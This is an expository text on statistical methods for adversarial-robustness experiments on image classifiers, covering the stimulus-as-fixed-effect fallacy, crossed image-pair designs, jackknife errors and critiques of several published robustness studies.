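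### Clark's argument about words

Treating images as random is a choice, and psychologists have argued for decades about the same choice for words. In a typical experiment, participants respond to 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Researchers used to average each participant's responses over the nouns and over the verbs, then test the difference against the variation between participants. A significant result shows that other people would probably respond in the same way to those 40 words, but the difference may not hold for nouns and verbs in general, since the chosen nouns may be unusually easy.

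The psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Researchers commit it when they treat the words in an experiment as fixed but draw conclusions about words in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the point with two possible titles for a brain-scanning paper. One lists the six words participants saw, and the other reports that a brain region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The usual statistics support only the first title, though almost any researcher would choose the second.

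In a robustness experiment, training runs take the place of participants and images take the place of words. Averaging each run over its images and comparing the runs leaves out the model-by-image term, because all runs of an architecture share those effects. The resulting standard error is right for the images in the test set and too small for new ones. With five runs per architecture and the variances above:

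| Images | Standard error for these images | Standard error for new images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| 10,000 | 1.29 | 1.32 |

Clark's objection is therefore serious with 100 images and almost irrelevant with 10,000. It also becomes more serious as the number of runs increases. With 50 runs per architecture on 100 images, the two standard errors would be 0.89 and 2.97.

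Westfall and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated brain scans, where adding participants made the error worse and adding stimuli reduced it. When stimuli varied moderately, allowing for that variation cut the standardized effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. They also sampled 100 published experiments, 63 of which used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalise beyond them. Yet they knew of no primary study in the field that had treated both participants and stimuli as random.

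Clark's remedy combines two F tests. F1 tests the difference against the variation between participants, F2 tests it against the variation between items, and the combined statistic is

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

Suppose the two architectures differ by 4 points, with five runs each and 1,000 images. The variance calculated from runs is 1.6 + 0.64 = 2.24, so F1 = 4²/2.24 = 7.1. The variance calculated from images is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so F2 = 4²/1.44 = 11.1. Then min F′ is 4.35, which equals 4² divided by the sum of the two variances, 3.68. The p-value is 0.028 for F1 and 0.049 for min F′.

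The sum counts the residual term of 0.64 twice, so min F′ is a little too strict. The correct variance is 3.04, which gives an F of 5.3 and a p-value of about 0.04. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, confirmed by simulation that min F′ is very conservative when items vary little or when participants respond to the treatment in nearly the same way. But in extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

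Psychologists later disagreed about how often they needed the correction. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that many researchers had misunderstood Clark. If an experimenter carefully matches the items in the two conditions, or shows every item in both, much of the item variation cancels and F1 may be enough. Attacking both architectures on the same images cancels the image effect but not the model-by-image effect, so the case for ignoring images still depends on having many of them.

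### When to average and when to keep the images

Averaging over images before the ANOVA gives one score per training run, so the calculations in the earlier sections apply unchanged. This is the simplest correct analysis if the conclusion concerns a fixed benchmark, such as the CIFAR-10 test set. It is also good enough for conclusions about new images if the model-by-image term is much smaller than the run term. In the example, the two terms are equal with 500 images, and with 10,000 images the model-by-image term is a twentieth of the run term.

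Keeping the image as a random effect is better when there are a few hundred images or fewer, or when the experimenter wants to know which kinds of image favour which architecture. A model with an image effect can also partly adjust for missing scores, for instance when each network's ASR covers a different set of images.

The usual tool is a mixed model, which contains both fixed and random effects. Here architecture is fixed, while run, image and model-by-image are random. A logistic version suits right-or-wrong outcomes better. The model needs all three random effects. Omitting the run effect is pseudoreplication even if the model includes an image effect, and omitting the model-by-image effect understates the uncertainty about new images. If each architecture has only one run, the run effect can't be separated from the architecture effect.

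Changing the design can make the mixed model unnecessary. Westfall and colleagues point out that the ordinary analysis is correct if every participant sees different stimuli. An experimenter with ten networks could likewise divide the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random into ten batches and attack each network on its own batch. The differences between run averages then include the variation between images, so an ordinary t test allows for new images. The variance is 2 × (4 + 2,500/1,000)/5 = 2.6, which gives a standard error of 1.61. This is slightly smaller than the 1.74 from attacking all ten networks on the same 1,000 images, which takes the same number of attacks. If there is enough computing time to attack every network on all 10,000 images, using the shared set is better, with a standard error of 1.32.

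### Three meanings of "image pair"

Some papers call the clean and attacked versions of one picture an image pair. These two versions are a before-and-after measurement of one image, so 1,000 such pairs are 1,000 images. Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever makes the image hard in both versions. (McNemar's test suits pairs of right-or-wrong outcomes.)

In an imitation attack, the pair is a source image and a target image. The attacker alters the source until the model's output for it resembles the output for the target, for example to make a face-recognition system mistake one person for another. Either image can make the attack easy or hard.

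In face verification, each test case is a pair of photographs even without an attack, because the system decides whether the two show the same person. An attack tries to reverse that decision. Both photographs usually come from one pool, and a single photograph can appear in many pairs.

Imitation and verification pairs can share images, and pairs that share an image are not independent. The same applies to model pairs in transfer attacks, which can share a model.

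### Sources crossed with targets

Suppose an experimenter attacks one network with m source images and n target images in every combination, and records the smallest perturbation that succeeds, in steps of 1/255. Each result is a sum:

score = mean + source + target + remainder

The average contains m source effects, n target effects and mn remainders, so

variance of the mean = source variance/m + target variance/n + remainder variance/(mn)

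If the variances are 4, 4 and 12, and there are 20 images of each kind, the variance of the mean is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.43 and the standard error is 0.66. Treating the 400 pairs as independent gives a variance of (4 + 4 + 12)/400 = 0.05 and a standard error of 0.22, which would make the confidence interval about a third of its proper width.

Disjoint pairs, in which each image appears only once, are independent if the experimenter draws the images independently. The variance of their average is then 20 divided by the number of pairs.

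| Design | Images | Attacks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sources × 20 targets, every combination | 40 | 400 | 0.66 |
| 20 sources × 20 targets, each image in five pairs | 40 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 20 disjoint pairs | 40 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 47 disjoint pairs | 94 | 47 | 0.65 |
| 400 disjoint pairs | 800 | 400 | 0.22 |

The 400 crossed pairs give about as much precision as 47 disjoint ones. If images are plentiful and attacks are slow, disjoint pairs are far more efficient. Crossing makes sense when suitable images are scarce, and even then running a quarter of the combinations gives nearly the full benefit. With crossed pairs, the experimenter can also find out whether the source or the target matters more, which isn't possible with disjoint pairs.

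For verification pairs from a single pool of k photographs, the same reasoning gives a variance of 4(photo variance)/k + (remainder variance)/(number of pairs). Forty photographs form 780 pairs. With a photo variance of 4 and a remainder variance of 12, the standard error is 0.64, compared with 0.16 if the pairs were independent. Photographs of the same person are also likely to resemble each other, and then the number of people matters more than the number of photographs.

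When two architectures are tested on the same pairs, the general source and target effects cancel. The remaining source and target terms measure how much the difference between the architectures varies across sources and across targets. These terms are again divided by m and n rather than by the number of pairs, and the run term from the first formula is added to them.

### How much the choice of images matters

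Ozbulak and colleagues measured how the choice of images affects transfer attacks between seven ImageNet models. They drew 1,000 images at random from the 19,025 that all seven models classified correctly, recorded the transfer success rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. For the same attack and models, the success rate varied by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples. They conclude that studies can reach conflicting results even with random sampling.

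The 12.5-point gap is larger than the typical difference between two samples because it separates the highest and lowest of 10,000. For a success rate near 50%, the standard deviation of one such sample is about 1.5 points. The extremes of 10,000 samples typically lie 7.7 standard deviations apart, or about 12 points, so sampling error explains nearly the whole gap. Two studies that each drew 1,000 images at random would differ by less than 4.3 points 95% of the time. That is still enough to reverse a close ranking taken from two papers that used different images.

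Choosing images non-randomly can distort the results far more. Ozbulak and colleagues called an image fragile if random noise or a change of contrast changed at least one model's answer, and hard otherwise. The table gives their supplementary results for attacks computed on ResNet-50 and tried on the older VGG-16, both convolutional networks.

| Attack | Success on fragile images | Success on hard images |
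|---|---|---|
| PGD (repeated small steps) | 50.9% | 14.8% |
| CW (searches for a small perturbation) | 27.4% | 4.6% |
| MI-FGSM (repeated steps with momentum) | 95.1% | 82.0% |

The gap is 36 points for PGD but only 13 for MI-FGSM, which succeeds on most images of either kind. The type of image therefore interacts with the attack, and a sample with too many hard images would exaggerate the difference between these two attacks. Part of the gap arises because VGG-16 was one of the seven models used to define which images were fragile.

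Ozbulak and colleagues also looked for a way to identify unusual images with less computation. The best predictor was the ratio of the model's second-highest class probability to its highest, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers under PGD. Removing the images with the highest and lowest ratios reduced the 12.5-point range to 7.6 points. Some of that reduction would occur whichever images were removed, because samples of 1,000 from a smaller pool have more images in common. Removing images also changes the population that the results describe. Recording the ratio and testing every model on the same images avoids both problems.

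In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues looked for images that resist attack. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three ImageNet classifiers all labelled correctly. Only 15,554 of these (3.6%) were still labelled correctly by all three after a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The three classifiers do well on these images because the images were selected for that, so the result for VGG-16, which had no part in the selection, is more informative. Under the same attack, VGG-16's accuracy was about 54% on the resistant images and at most 0.7% on random subsets of ImageNet. The difference isn't due to using Flickr, because VGG-16 kept its answer on only 3 to 4% of the other Flickr images. Resistance to attack therefore depends partly on the image, which is what a large image effect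 means.

The resistant images also separated models that random images could not. Three networks outside the selection, ShuffleNet, MobileNet and MNASNet, scored 41%, 55% and 58% on them, but all three scored zero on a sample of non-resistant images. This is the floor problem again, and lowering the budget would solve it better than picking unusual images. The resistant set has no images for 396 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its ranking of the networks may not hold for other images.

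*Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2022) uses pairs of categories. The researchers randomly picked ten pairs of source and target categories, such as abacus and bannister, and took ten images from each source category. They used two methods to attack ten convolutional networks, trying to make each network classify each image as its target category. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 attempts per method.

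The 1,000 attempts cover only ten category pairs, so the sample size for a conclusion about categories in general is ten. The design also can't separate the effect of the source category from that of the target, because every abacus image had "bannister" as its target and no other image did. If those attacks were unusually hard, the cause could be the source, the target or the combination. Giving each of the ten images in a source category a different target would have covered all 100 combinations with the same number of attempts. Source and target effects would still average over ten categories each, but effects specific to one combination would average over 100 combinations instead of ten.

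Chitic and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the network gave the target category a probability of at least 0.999. The white-box method succeeded 549 times, and the black-box method, which sends queries to the network, succeeded 716 times. The black-box method succeeded in 80% of the cases where the white-box method did and in 62% of the cases where it failed, so the same combinations of image and network tended to be easy for both.

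They analysed only the 437 combinations where both attacks succeeded, which came from 84 of the 100 images. This makes the two sets of altered images comparable, as they intended, since they were studying how the attacks work and not which one is stronger. It also gives more weight to images that are easy to attack, because an image enters the analysis once for every network on which both attacks succeeded.

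### Tests on matched images

When all models are tested on the same images, an analysis can compare the models image by image or ignore that the images are the same. Two studies of image models, neither of them about attacks, made different choices.

*Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition to find dividing cells in microscope images. The competition compared 14 detection systems on 100 test images, ten from each of ten kinds of tumour. The researchers gave each system an F1 score on every image. This score, which is unrelated to Clark's F1, combines the share of the system's detections that were right with the share of dividing cells that it found. The researchers then ran a one-way ANOVA, followed by Tukey's test.

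The ANOVA gave F = 7.3 with 13 and 1,386 degrees of freedom. Since 14 × 100 − 14 = 1,386, the analysis treated the 1,400 scores from 14 systems on 100 images as independent and had no image effect. Differences in difficulty between images therefore went into the error term, although every system was tested on the same images. This probably made the test less likely to detect real differences between systems. The winning system scored 0.764 over all images and one of the organisers' reference systems scored 0.714, but Tukey's test found no significant difference between them. Adding image as a factor would have removed the differences in difficulty from the error term and left it with 13 × 99 = 1,287 degrees of freedom.

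Leaving out the image effect has the opposite consequence for comparisons between tumours. Aubreville and colleagues compared tumours using a mixed model with a random effect for team but none for image. Its standard error of 0.026 matches a calculation that treats the 140 scores per tumour as independent, although they came from only ten images. If half of the unexplained variance came from images, the standard error would be about 0.072. The largest difference from the reference tumour, 0.135, would then be 1.9 standard errors instead of 5.1 and would no longer be significant.

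The F1 score for a single image can also depend heavily on one cell. If an image has one dividing cell and a system misses it, the score falls from 1 to 0, but missing one cell among 100 hardly changes it. Aubreville and colleagues therefore also resampled the images and calculated F1 from the combined counts. Robust accuracy doesn't have this problem, because every image counts equally.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured how little of an image a classifier needs to give the same answer as it does for the whole image. They tested 15 models, three from each of five architecture families, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the three models within each family using the Friedman test, with images in place of datasets, so an image on which every model needs many pixels doesn't affect the result. The models differed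 significantly in every family except Inception (p = 0.36), an older convolutional design.

Kelly and colleagues compared the families with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and ignores the matching. The result was extremely significant, but the test treats every image as an independent observation of a family, even though each family had only three models.

Averaging over the images first gives a fairer test. An ANOVA on the 15 averages that Kelly and colleagues report for their labelled images has F = 54 with 4 and 10 degrees of freedom, so the families still differ clearly. The HSD is 4.6% of the image area:

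| Family | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| Inception | 24.0% |
| ResNet | 14.0% |
| ViT | 11.9% |
| ConvNext | 6.5% |
| EVA | 6.3% |

Eight of the ten pairs of families differ significantly. The exceptions are ResNet with ViT and ConvNext with EVA. However, the differences may not be due to architecture, because the models also differ in size, input resolution and pretraining data.

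## Experiments that train a model for every combination

An experimenter who trains every network chooses its architecture, dataset and training method. If the networks in two cells differ only in architecture, any difference in their robustness comes from the architecture or from chance, and replicates show how large chance differences are. This design therefore gives the strongest grounds for saying that a factor causes a difference. However, changing a factor's level, such as switching to CIFAR-10 or to a vision transformer, usually changes other things too, which makes the factor's own effect hard to isolate.

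### Digits, objects and blends of the two

Kunhardt and colleagues trained three architectures: LeNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet50, a much deeper one; and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. They trained some networks to identify handwritten digits (MNIST) and others to identify objects in photographs (CIFAR-10). These datasets differ in both images and task, so the researchers also averaged digits with photographs, pixel by pixel. They trained some networks to identify the digit in each blended image and others to identify the object.

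This gives 12 cells with 20 runs in each, or 240 networks. The researchers attacked them all with single-step FGSM and calculated R, the average share of its original accuracy that a network keeps over budgets from 0 to 0.3. The mean values for fully trained ResNet50 networks were:

| | Naming digits | Naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.572 (MNIST) | 0.139 (CIFAR-10) |
| Blended images | 0.296 | 0.084 |

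The advantage of digits over objects also held in the blends for all three architectures. This result is more informative because the images have the same statistics for both tasks. However, the tasks can still differ in how easy the target is to see. An MNIST digit is bright on a dark background and probably stands out more in a blend than the object does.

Each row of the table compares tasks, and each column compares images. Kunhardt and colleagues do not discuss a weakness in the column comparison. Averaging two pictures halves the contrast of both, so a given budget is twice as large relative to the digit in a blend as in the original. Part of the fall from 0.572 to 0.296 may therefore come from lower contrast rather than from the distracting photograph. Training networks on MNIST digits at half contrast would separate the two explanations.

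The analysis used Welch's t test, which allows for unequal variances but treats the two groups as unpaired. The runs were paired, since the runs on every dataset started from the same 20 sets of weights. If good starting weights help on both datasets, an unpaired test overstates the uncertainty and misses some real differences. This cannot have affected the main result, because the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 for ResNet50 is 0.433, 35 times its unpaired standard error.

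The researchers tested at the 5% level and mention no correction for multiple tests. Their tables mark seven kinds of comparison for three architectures at six stages of training, a total of 126 tests. If there were no real differences, about six would be significant by chance. The large differences easily meet the Bonferroni threshold of p < 0.0004, but some smaller ones do not. For example, the study reports that ResNet50 networks were less robust on CIFAR-10 if they had first learned MNIST (0.115 against 0.139). The published means and standard deviations give p = 0.04 for this difference. A paired test could give a much smaller p-value, but it requires the scores of the individual runs.

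FGSM is a larger problem than either of these. Any change allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so accuracy under a perfect attack cannot rise with the budget. Some of the CIFAR-10 curves rose, which shows that FGSM missed changes that would have fooled the network. Kunhardt and colleagues argue that a weak attack is enough because they were not testing a defence. This would hold if FGSM overstated robustness equally on both datasets, which they did not check with a stronger attack.

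### The interaction, recalculated

Kunhardt and colleagues tested each architecture separately and did not test whether the effect of the dataset differs between architectures. Their appendix gives the mean and standard deviation of R in every cell, which is enough to calculate this interaction. The figures below are for fully trained networks. They are calculated from those values and do not appear in the paper.

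| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.423 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 4.1 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.279 | 9.2 |

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.716 | 2 | 664 |
| Dataset | 4.298 | 1 | 7,971 |
| Interaction | 0.150 | 2 | 139 |
| Error | 0.061 | 114 | |

The interaction is far larger than chance would explain, although it accounts for only 3% of the total variation. The F test is doubtful because the standard deviations range from 0.0003 to 0.040, so the largest variance is about 21,000 times the smallest. Comparing the architectures in pairs, using only the variances of the cells involved, avoids this problem. The effect of the dataset is 0.145 larger for LeNet than for the fully connected network (standard error 0.003) and 0.155 larger for ResNet50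 than for the fully connected network (standard error 0.012). The effects for LeNet and ResNet50 differ by only 0.010 (standard error 0.013), so the interaction comes mainly from the difference between the fully connected network and the two convolutional ones.

Measured as a ratio, the fully connected network is the most sensitive to the dataset. The absolute drops in R do not show that convolutional networks are more sensitive, because the fully connected network had an R of only 0.313 on MNIST and could not have lost 0.42. Its R on CIFAR-10 was also close to the lowest value the method can produce. The smallest nonzero budget was 0.0125, and even if accuracy fell to zero there, the trapezoid rule would still give R = (0.0125/2)/0.3 = 0.021.

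The architectures rank in the same order on both datasets, so these results give no reason to choose a different architecture for each. The order does depend on how long the networks trained. In the paper's appendix, LeNet had an R of 0.544 after 50 passes over the MNIST training images, and ResNet50 had 0.405. ResNet50 was still at 0.487 after 100 passes and reached 0.572 only at the last measurement, after 125, so stopping earlier would have put LeNet first. These results contradict a caption in the paper that describes ResNet50 as apparently the most robust architecture "independent of learning dynamics".

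### Sixty detectors and 3,540 pairs

Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors for a factorial experiment on transfer attacks, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The architectures served as backbones (the main body of a network), and pretraining was either on ImageNet or on face recognition. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulated face, such as swapped or edited faces, and the fifth contained all four types. The detectors form 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs. Order matters because an attack computed on detector A and tried on B may do better or worse than one computed on B and tried on A.

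The researchers used two attacks to alter 2,000 manipulated images against each source detector, with a budget of 8/255. One was a version of AutoAttack adapted to two classes. The other, CW-EOT, looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and added noise. Both attacks fooled the source detector more than 99% of the time on average, so any low transfer to other detectors is not due to the attacks failing on the source.

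The main question was whether attacks transfer better between detectors that have something in common. Comparing the average attack success rate (ASR) for pairs with the same backbone against the average for all other pairs is slightly biased, even in a complete factorial experiment, because a detector cannot be paired with itself. Each detector has nine possible partners with its own backbone, of which four share its pretraining (44%) and one shares its training set (11%). Of its 50 partners with other backbones, 25 share its pretraining (50%) and ten share its training set (20%). Pairs with the same backbone are therefore less likely to share pretraining or a training set. If the effects are additive, the comparison would underestimate the backbone effect under CW-EOT by about 3 points.

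Matched contrasts remove the imbalance. To measure the effect of sharing a backbone, Mamede and colleagues fixed the pretraining and training set of the source and, separately, those of the target. For example, the source might be pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces, while the target is pretrained on face recognition and trained on edited faces. With six backbones for each, there are 36 pairs, six with a shared backbone and 30 without. The difference in average ASR between these two groups is one matched comparison. There are 2 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 100 combinations of conditions, but in ten of them the source and target conditions are identical, so a shared backbone would mean the same detector. The researchers averaged the differences over the other 90.

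They used the same method for the other characteristics. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | CW-EOT minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) | −8.9 (−11.3 to −6.4) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) | 11.9 (7.0 to 16.7) |
| Training set | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) | 15.8 (11.9 to 19.8) |
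| Architecture family | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) | 3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |

The last column measures interactions between the attack and what the detectors share. A shared backbone has its largest effect under AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data have their largest effects under CW-EOT. After Holm's correction over all 19 tests in the study, every effect in the two middle columns is significant, and so is every interaction except the one for architecture family.

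The study also tested whether some kinds of detector are better sources than others, and found no significant differences. Under AutoAttack, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.3 points lower than in the other direction, with an interval from −4.5 to −0.1. This interval excludes zero, but the corrected p-value is 0.28. The two can disagree because the intervals are not corrected for multiple tests.

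### Deleting whole detectors

The confidence intervals have to allow for the dependence between pairs that share a detector. If one training run happens to produce a detector that is easy to fool, the ASR rises in all 59 pairs where that detector is the target. Treating the 3,540 pairs as independent would count this one accident as 59 separate pieces of evidence.

The method that Mamede and colleagues used, leaving out one detector at a time along with all of its pairs, is a jackknife. If G is the number of detectors and Δ₍₋g₎ is the estimate without detector g, the standard error is

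SE = √[ ((G − 1)/G) × Σ (Δ₍₋g₎ − average of the Δ₍₋g₎)² ]

The multiplier on the sum is so large because leaving out one of the 60 detectors changes the estimate very little. For a simple average, the formula gives the usual standard error exactly. For example, leaving out each of the values 2, 4 and 9 in turn gives averages of 6.5, 5.5 and 3. The squared deviations of these averages from their mean of 5 add up to 6.5, so the standard error is √(2/3 × 6.5) = 2.08. Dividing the standard deviation of the three original values by √3 gives the same result.

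The choice of what to leave out greatly affects the standard error. CW-EOT's average ASR was 12.3 points higher than AutoAttack's, with a jackknife standard error of 1.5 points. Even if the difference between the two attacks had a standard deviation of 30 points across pairs, which would be a lot, treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 30/√3,540 = 0.5 points, a third of the jackknife value.

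The jackknife treats the 60 detectors as independent, which is not quite right because the five detectors with the same backbone and pretraining all started from the same pretrained weights. The experiment therefore contains only 12 pretrained networks, and leaving out one detector keeps four others that started from the same weights. As a result, the intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about newly pretrained networks.

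Shared starting weights also complicate the largest effect in the table, the 22.3 points for backbone. In 40 of the 90 matched comparisons, the source and target had the same kind of pretraining, so the pairs with the same backbone shared their starting weights as well as their architecture. The 22.3 points therefore combine the effects of both. Separate averages for those 40 comparisons and the other 50 would show how much is due to architecture alone, and the study's published data should make this easy. The pretraining effect has less of this problem, because the source and target had different backbones, and so different starting weights, in 750 of its 870 comparisons. However, training settings also differed with the kind of pretraining. The researchers tuned the settings for each backbone in the face-recognition group and used the AdamW optimiser for all six, while five of the six ImageNet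 backbones used Adam.

Mamede and colleagues trained one detector for each combination, using the same random seed throughout. This is acceptable for the average contrasts, because chance differences between training runs partly cancel over 60 detectors and the jackknife reflects what remains. Neither safeguard applies to claims about a single combination. As a further check, they repeated the analysis leaving out all the detectors with one backbone, or all those with one training set. The main effects kept their signs, and the strongest effects under each attack stayed the same.

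### The average attacker and the best one

Averaged over all possible sources, the ASR against a detector was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The detectors appeared much less resistant to transfer attacks when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any version of it fooled the target, whichever source and attack had produced that version. By this measure, the average ASR was 96.4% with all 59 other detectors as sources. It was 64.5% after they left out sources that had the target's backbone or whose training data included the target's whole training set.

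The main objection to comparing means is that an attacker does not choose a source at random and needs only one that works. Comparing means can even lead to choosing the wrong model. Suppose three sources all fool target X on the same 20 of 100 images, while each fools target Y on a different 10. The average ASR is 20% for X and 10% for Y, so Y looks more robust. But an attacker who can try all three sources succeeds on 20% of images against X and 30% against Y.

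The worst case can itself be the response variable. Each of the 60 detectors has a worst-case ASR, and an experimenter can analyse these 60 scores by backbone, pretraining and training set. The experimenter must first decide what to maximise over and what to average over. It makes sense to take the worst case over sources and attacks, because the attacker chooses them, and to average over training runs, because the attacker does not choose the defender's random seed. For images, the choice depends on what the attacker can do. The average is appropriate if the attacker needs to get one particular picture past a detector, and the worst case is appropriate if the attacker can make many fakes and submit the easiest one.

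A worst-case score can only rise as the experimenter adds sources or attacks, so scores from studies with different collections of sources are not comparable. The restricted test used 30 or 40 sources and two attacks for each target, which gives 60 or 80 versions of every image. An attacker would have to try them on the target to find one that works, so Mamede and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound, not the expected success of an attacker without feedback. The score can also leave almost no room for differences between detectors. With all 59 sources allowed, half of the detectors had an ASR of at least 99.8%. The ASR from the restricted test would be a better response variable for a factorial analysis.

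### The same recipe for 49 architectures

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, compared many more architectures, but with a less complete design. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for at most 100 passes over the data, with the same data augmentation and schedule. On one measure, worst-case robustness over several attacks, transformers did better than convolutional networks of similar size, and so did MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention.

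The training recipe differed only in the optimiser. The convolutional networks used SGD, while the transformers and MLP-Mixers used AdamW because their training can fail with SGD. The optimiser is therefore completely confounded with this division between architectures. Tang and colleagues also tested AdamW on some convolutional networks. Switching to it raised the robust accuracy of a small network, MobileNetV3, from 11.4% to 21.6% under one attack, but usually lowered the robustness of ResNet and RegNetX, two families of ordinary convolutional networks. If AdamW affected transformers as it affected these two families, it could not explain the transformers' lead, but the design cannot test whether it did.

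The shared recipe also did not suit every architecture. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, reached 66.7% clean accuracy with the shared recipe and 75.1% with settings chosen for transformers. But at the smallest budgets, its worst-case robustness was higher with the shared recipe (22.3%) than with the transformer settings (18.7%), so part of its apparent robustness depends on a recipe that few people would use for it. At the middle budgets, its worst-case robustness was below 0.1% with either recipe, so only the smallest budgets are useful for comparison.

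Tang and colleagues also tested 11 training techniques, but only on a few architectures each, because training all the combinations would have taken too long. Their results still show some interactions. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 by 18.5 points but that of ViT-B/16 by only 6.5. The ranking of the two architectures also depended on the attack, with ViT more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. This is a reason for caution about the architecture ranking in Kunhardt and colleagues, who used only FGSM.

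### Every architecture in a search space

Architectures usually differ in many ways at once, but researchers can instead build them from a fixed set of parts and test every combination. NAS-Bench-201 is a collection of small image classifiers made for research on automatic network design. Each classifier repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection holds one of five operations, such as a convolution, an average of neighbouring values, or nothing. This is a factorial design with six factors at five levels each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Many of the blocks are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 distinct architectures.

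Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 architectures after ordinary training on each of three datasets. Among 408 architectures with the same number of parameters, accuracy averaged over all the attacks ranged from 21% to 40%. If these architectures were equally robust, the best and worst would still differ by about six standard deviations by chance, so chance could explain this range only if training runs had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The 20 most robust of the 408 mostly had two convolutions in sequence. Jung and colleagues treat the link between this arrangement and robustness as a hypothesis. The complete design offers a good way to test it because each operation occurs at each connection with every arrangement of the others.

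In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained the same architectures on three datasets, using three random seeds for each combination of architecture and dataset. This required training about 58,000 networks and took about 107,000 GPU hours. The design is a full factorial experiment with replicates, and an ANOVA of architecture and dataset would have 38,796 degrees of freedom for error.

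The ranking of the architectures was similar on all three datasets, which suggests few large reversals between datasets, at least among small networks built from the same five operations. The best architectures could still change order, because a high correlation over thousands of architectures depends mostly on separating good designs from poor ones. The best designs were very close in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one search method found architectures that averaged 47.8% accuracy under the PGD attack when it used only clean accuracy to choose them, and 48.1% when it used accuracy under PGD.

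The training method appeared to matter more. Wu and colleagues compared their ranking of architectures under PGD, at a budget of 8/255, with that of Jung and colleagues. The rank correlation was only 0.38, which looks like a strong interaction between architecture and training method. Under FGSM at the same budget, however, the correlation was 0.93. A floor effect probably explains much of this difference. Networks with ordinary training score close to zero under a repeated attack like PGD at 8/255, so their order may reflect tiny differences. The two studies also used different training lengths and PGD settings. A comparison at a smaller budget, where the ordinary networks still score well above zero, would test the interaction better.

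### How much training runs differ

Experiments with one run per cell depend on training runs being similar. For robust accuracy after adversarial training, they often are. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*

(2021) reports four runs of each of two training methods on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points under an ℓ∞ attack. The paper also counted the images that were still classified correctly under attacks in all three of its measures of perturbation size. This worst-case score had standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.8 points, so it was not clearly noisier than the ℓ∞ score. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs with robust accuracies between 22.1% and 22.5% and a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Croce and colleagues repeated only the attack, running AutoAttack with four seeds on each of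 four fixed models, and the accuracy hardly changed.

In Le and Cao's experiments, certified robustness varied far more than clean accuracy. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because they stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached a set threshold, which keeps the clean accuracies close together. The large spread in certified robustness on handwritten digits still seems to be real. When Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves, the networks' results on one half had a correlation of at least 0.97 with their results on the other.

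On a second dataset, photographs of Mars that may show frost, the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31. At that value, only about half of the variance in the full 100-image scores reflects differences that would carry over to new images. The rest comes from which images each network happened to pass. Ten networks are too few to estimate this correlation well, but the result shows that part of the spread between seeds can come from testing on too few images.

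Changing the seed may also miss much of the variation that matters. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured ordinary performance on five tasks, changing one source of randomness at a time over 200 runs. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. In simulations based on these measurements, comparing two methods by one run each gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of differences large enough to matter.

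More runs help less than expected if they all share the same arbitrary choices, such as one set of tuned training settings. If σ² is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

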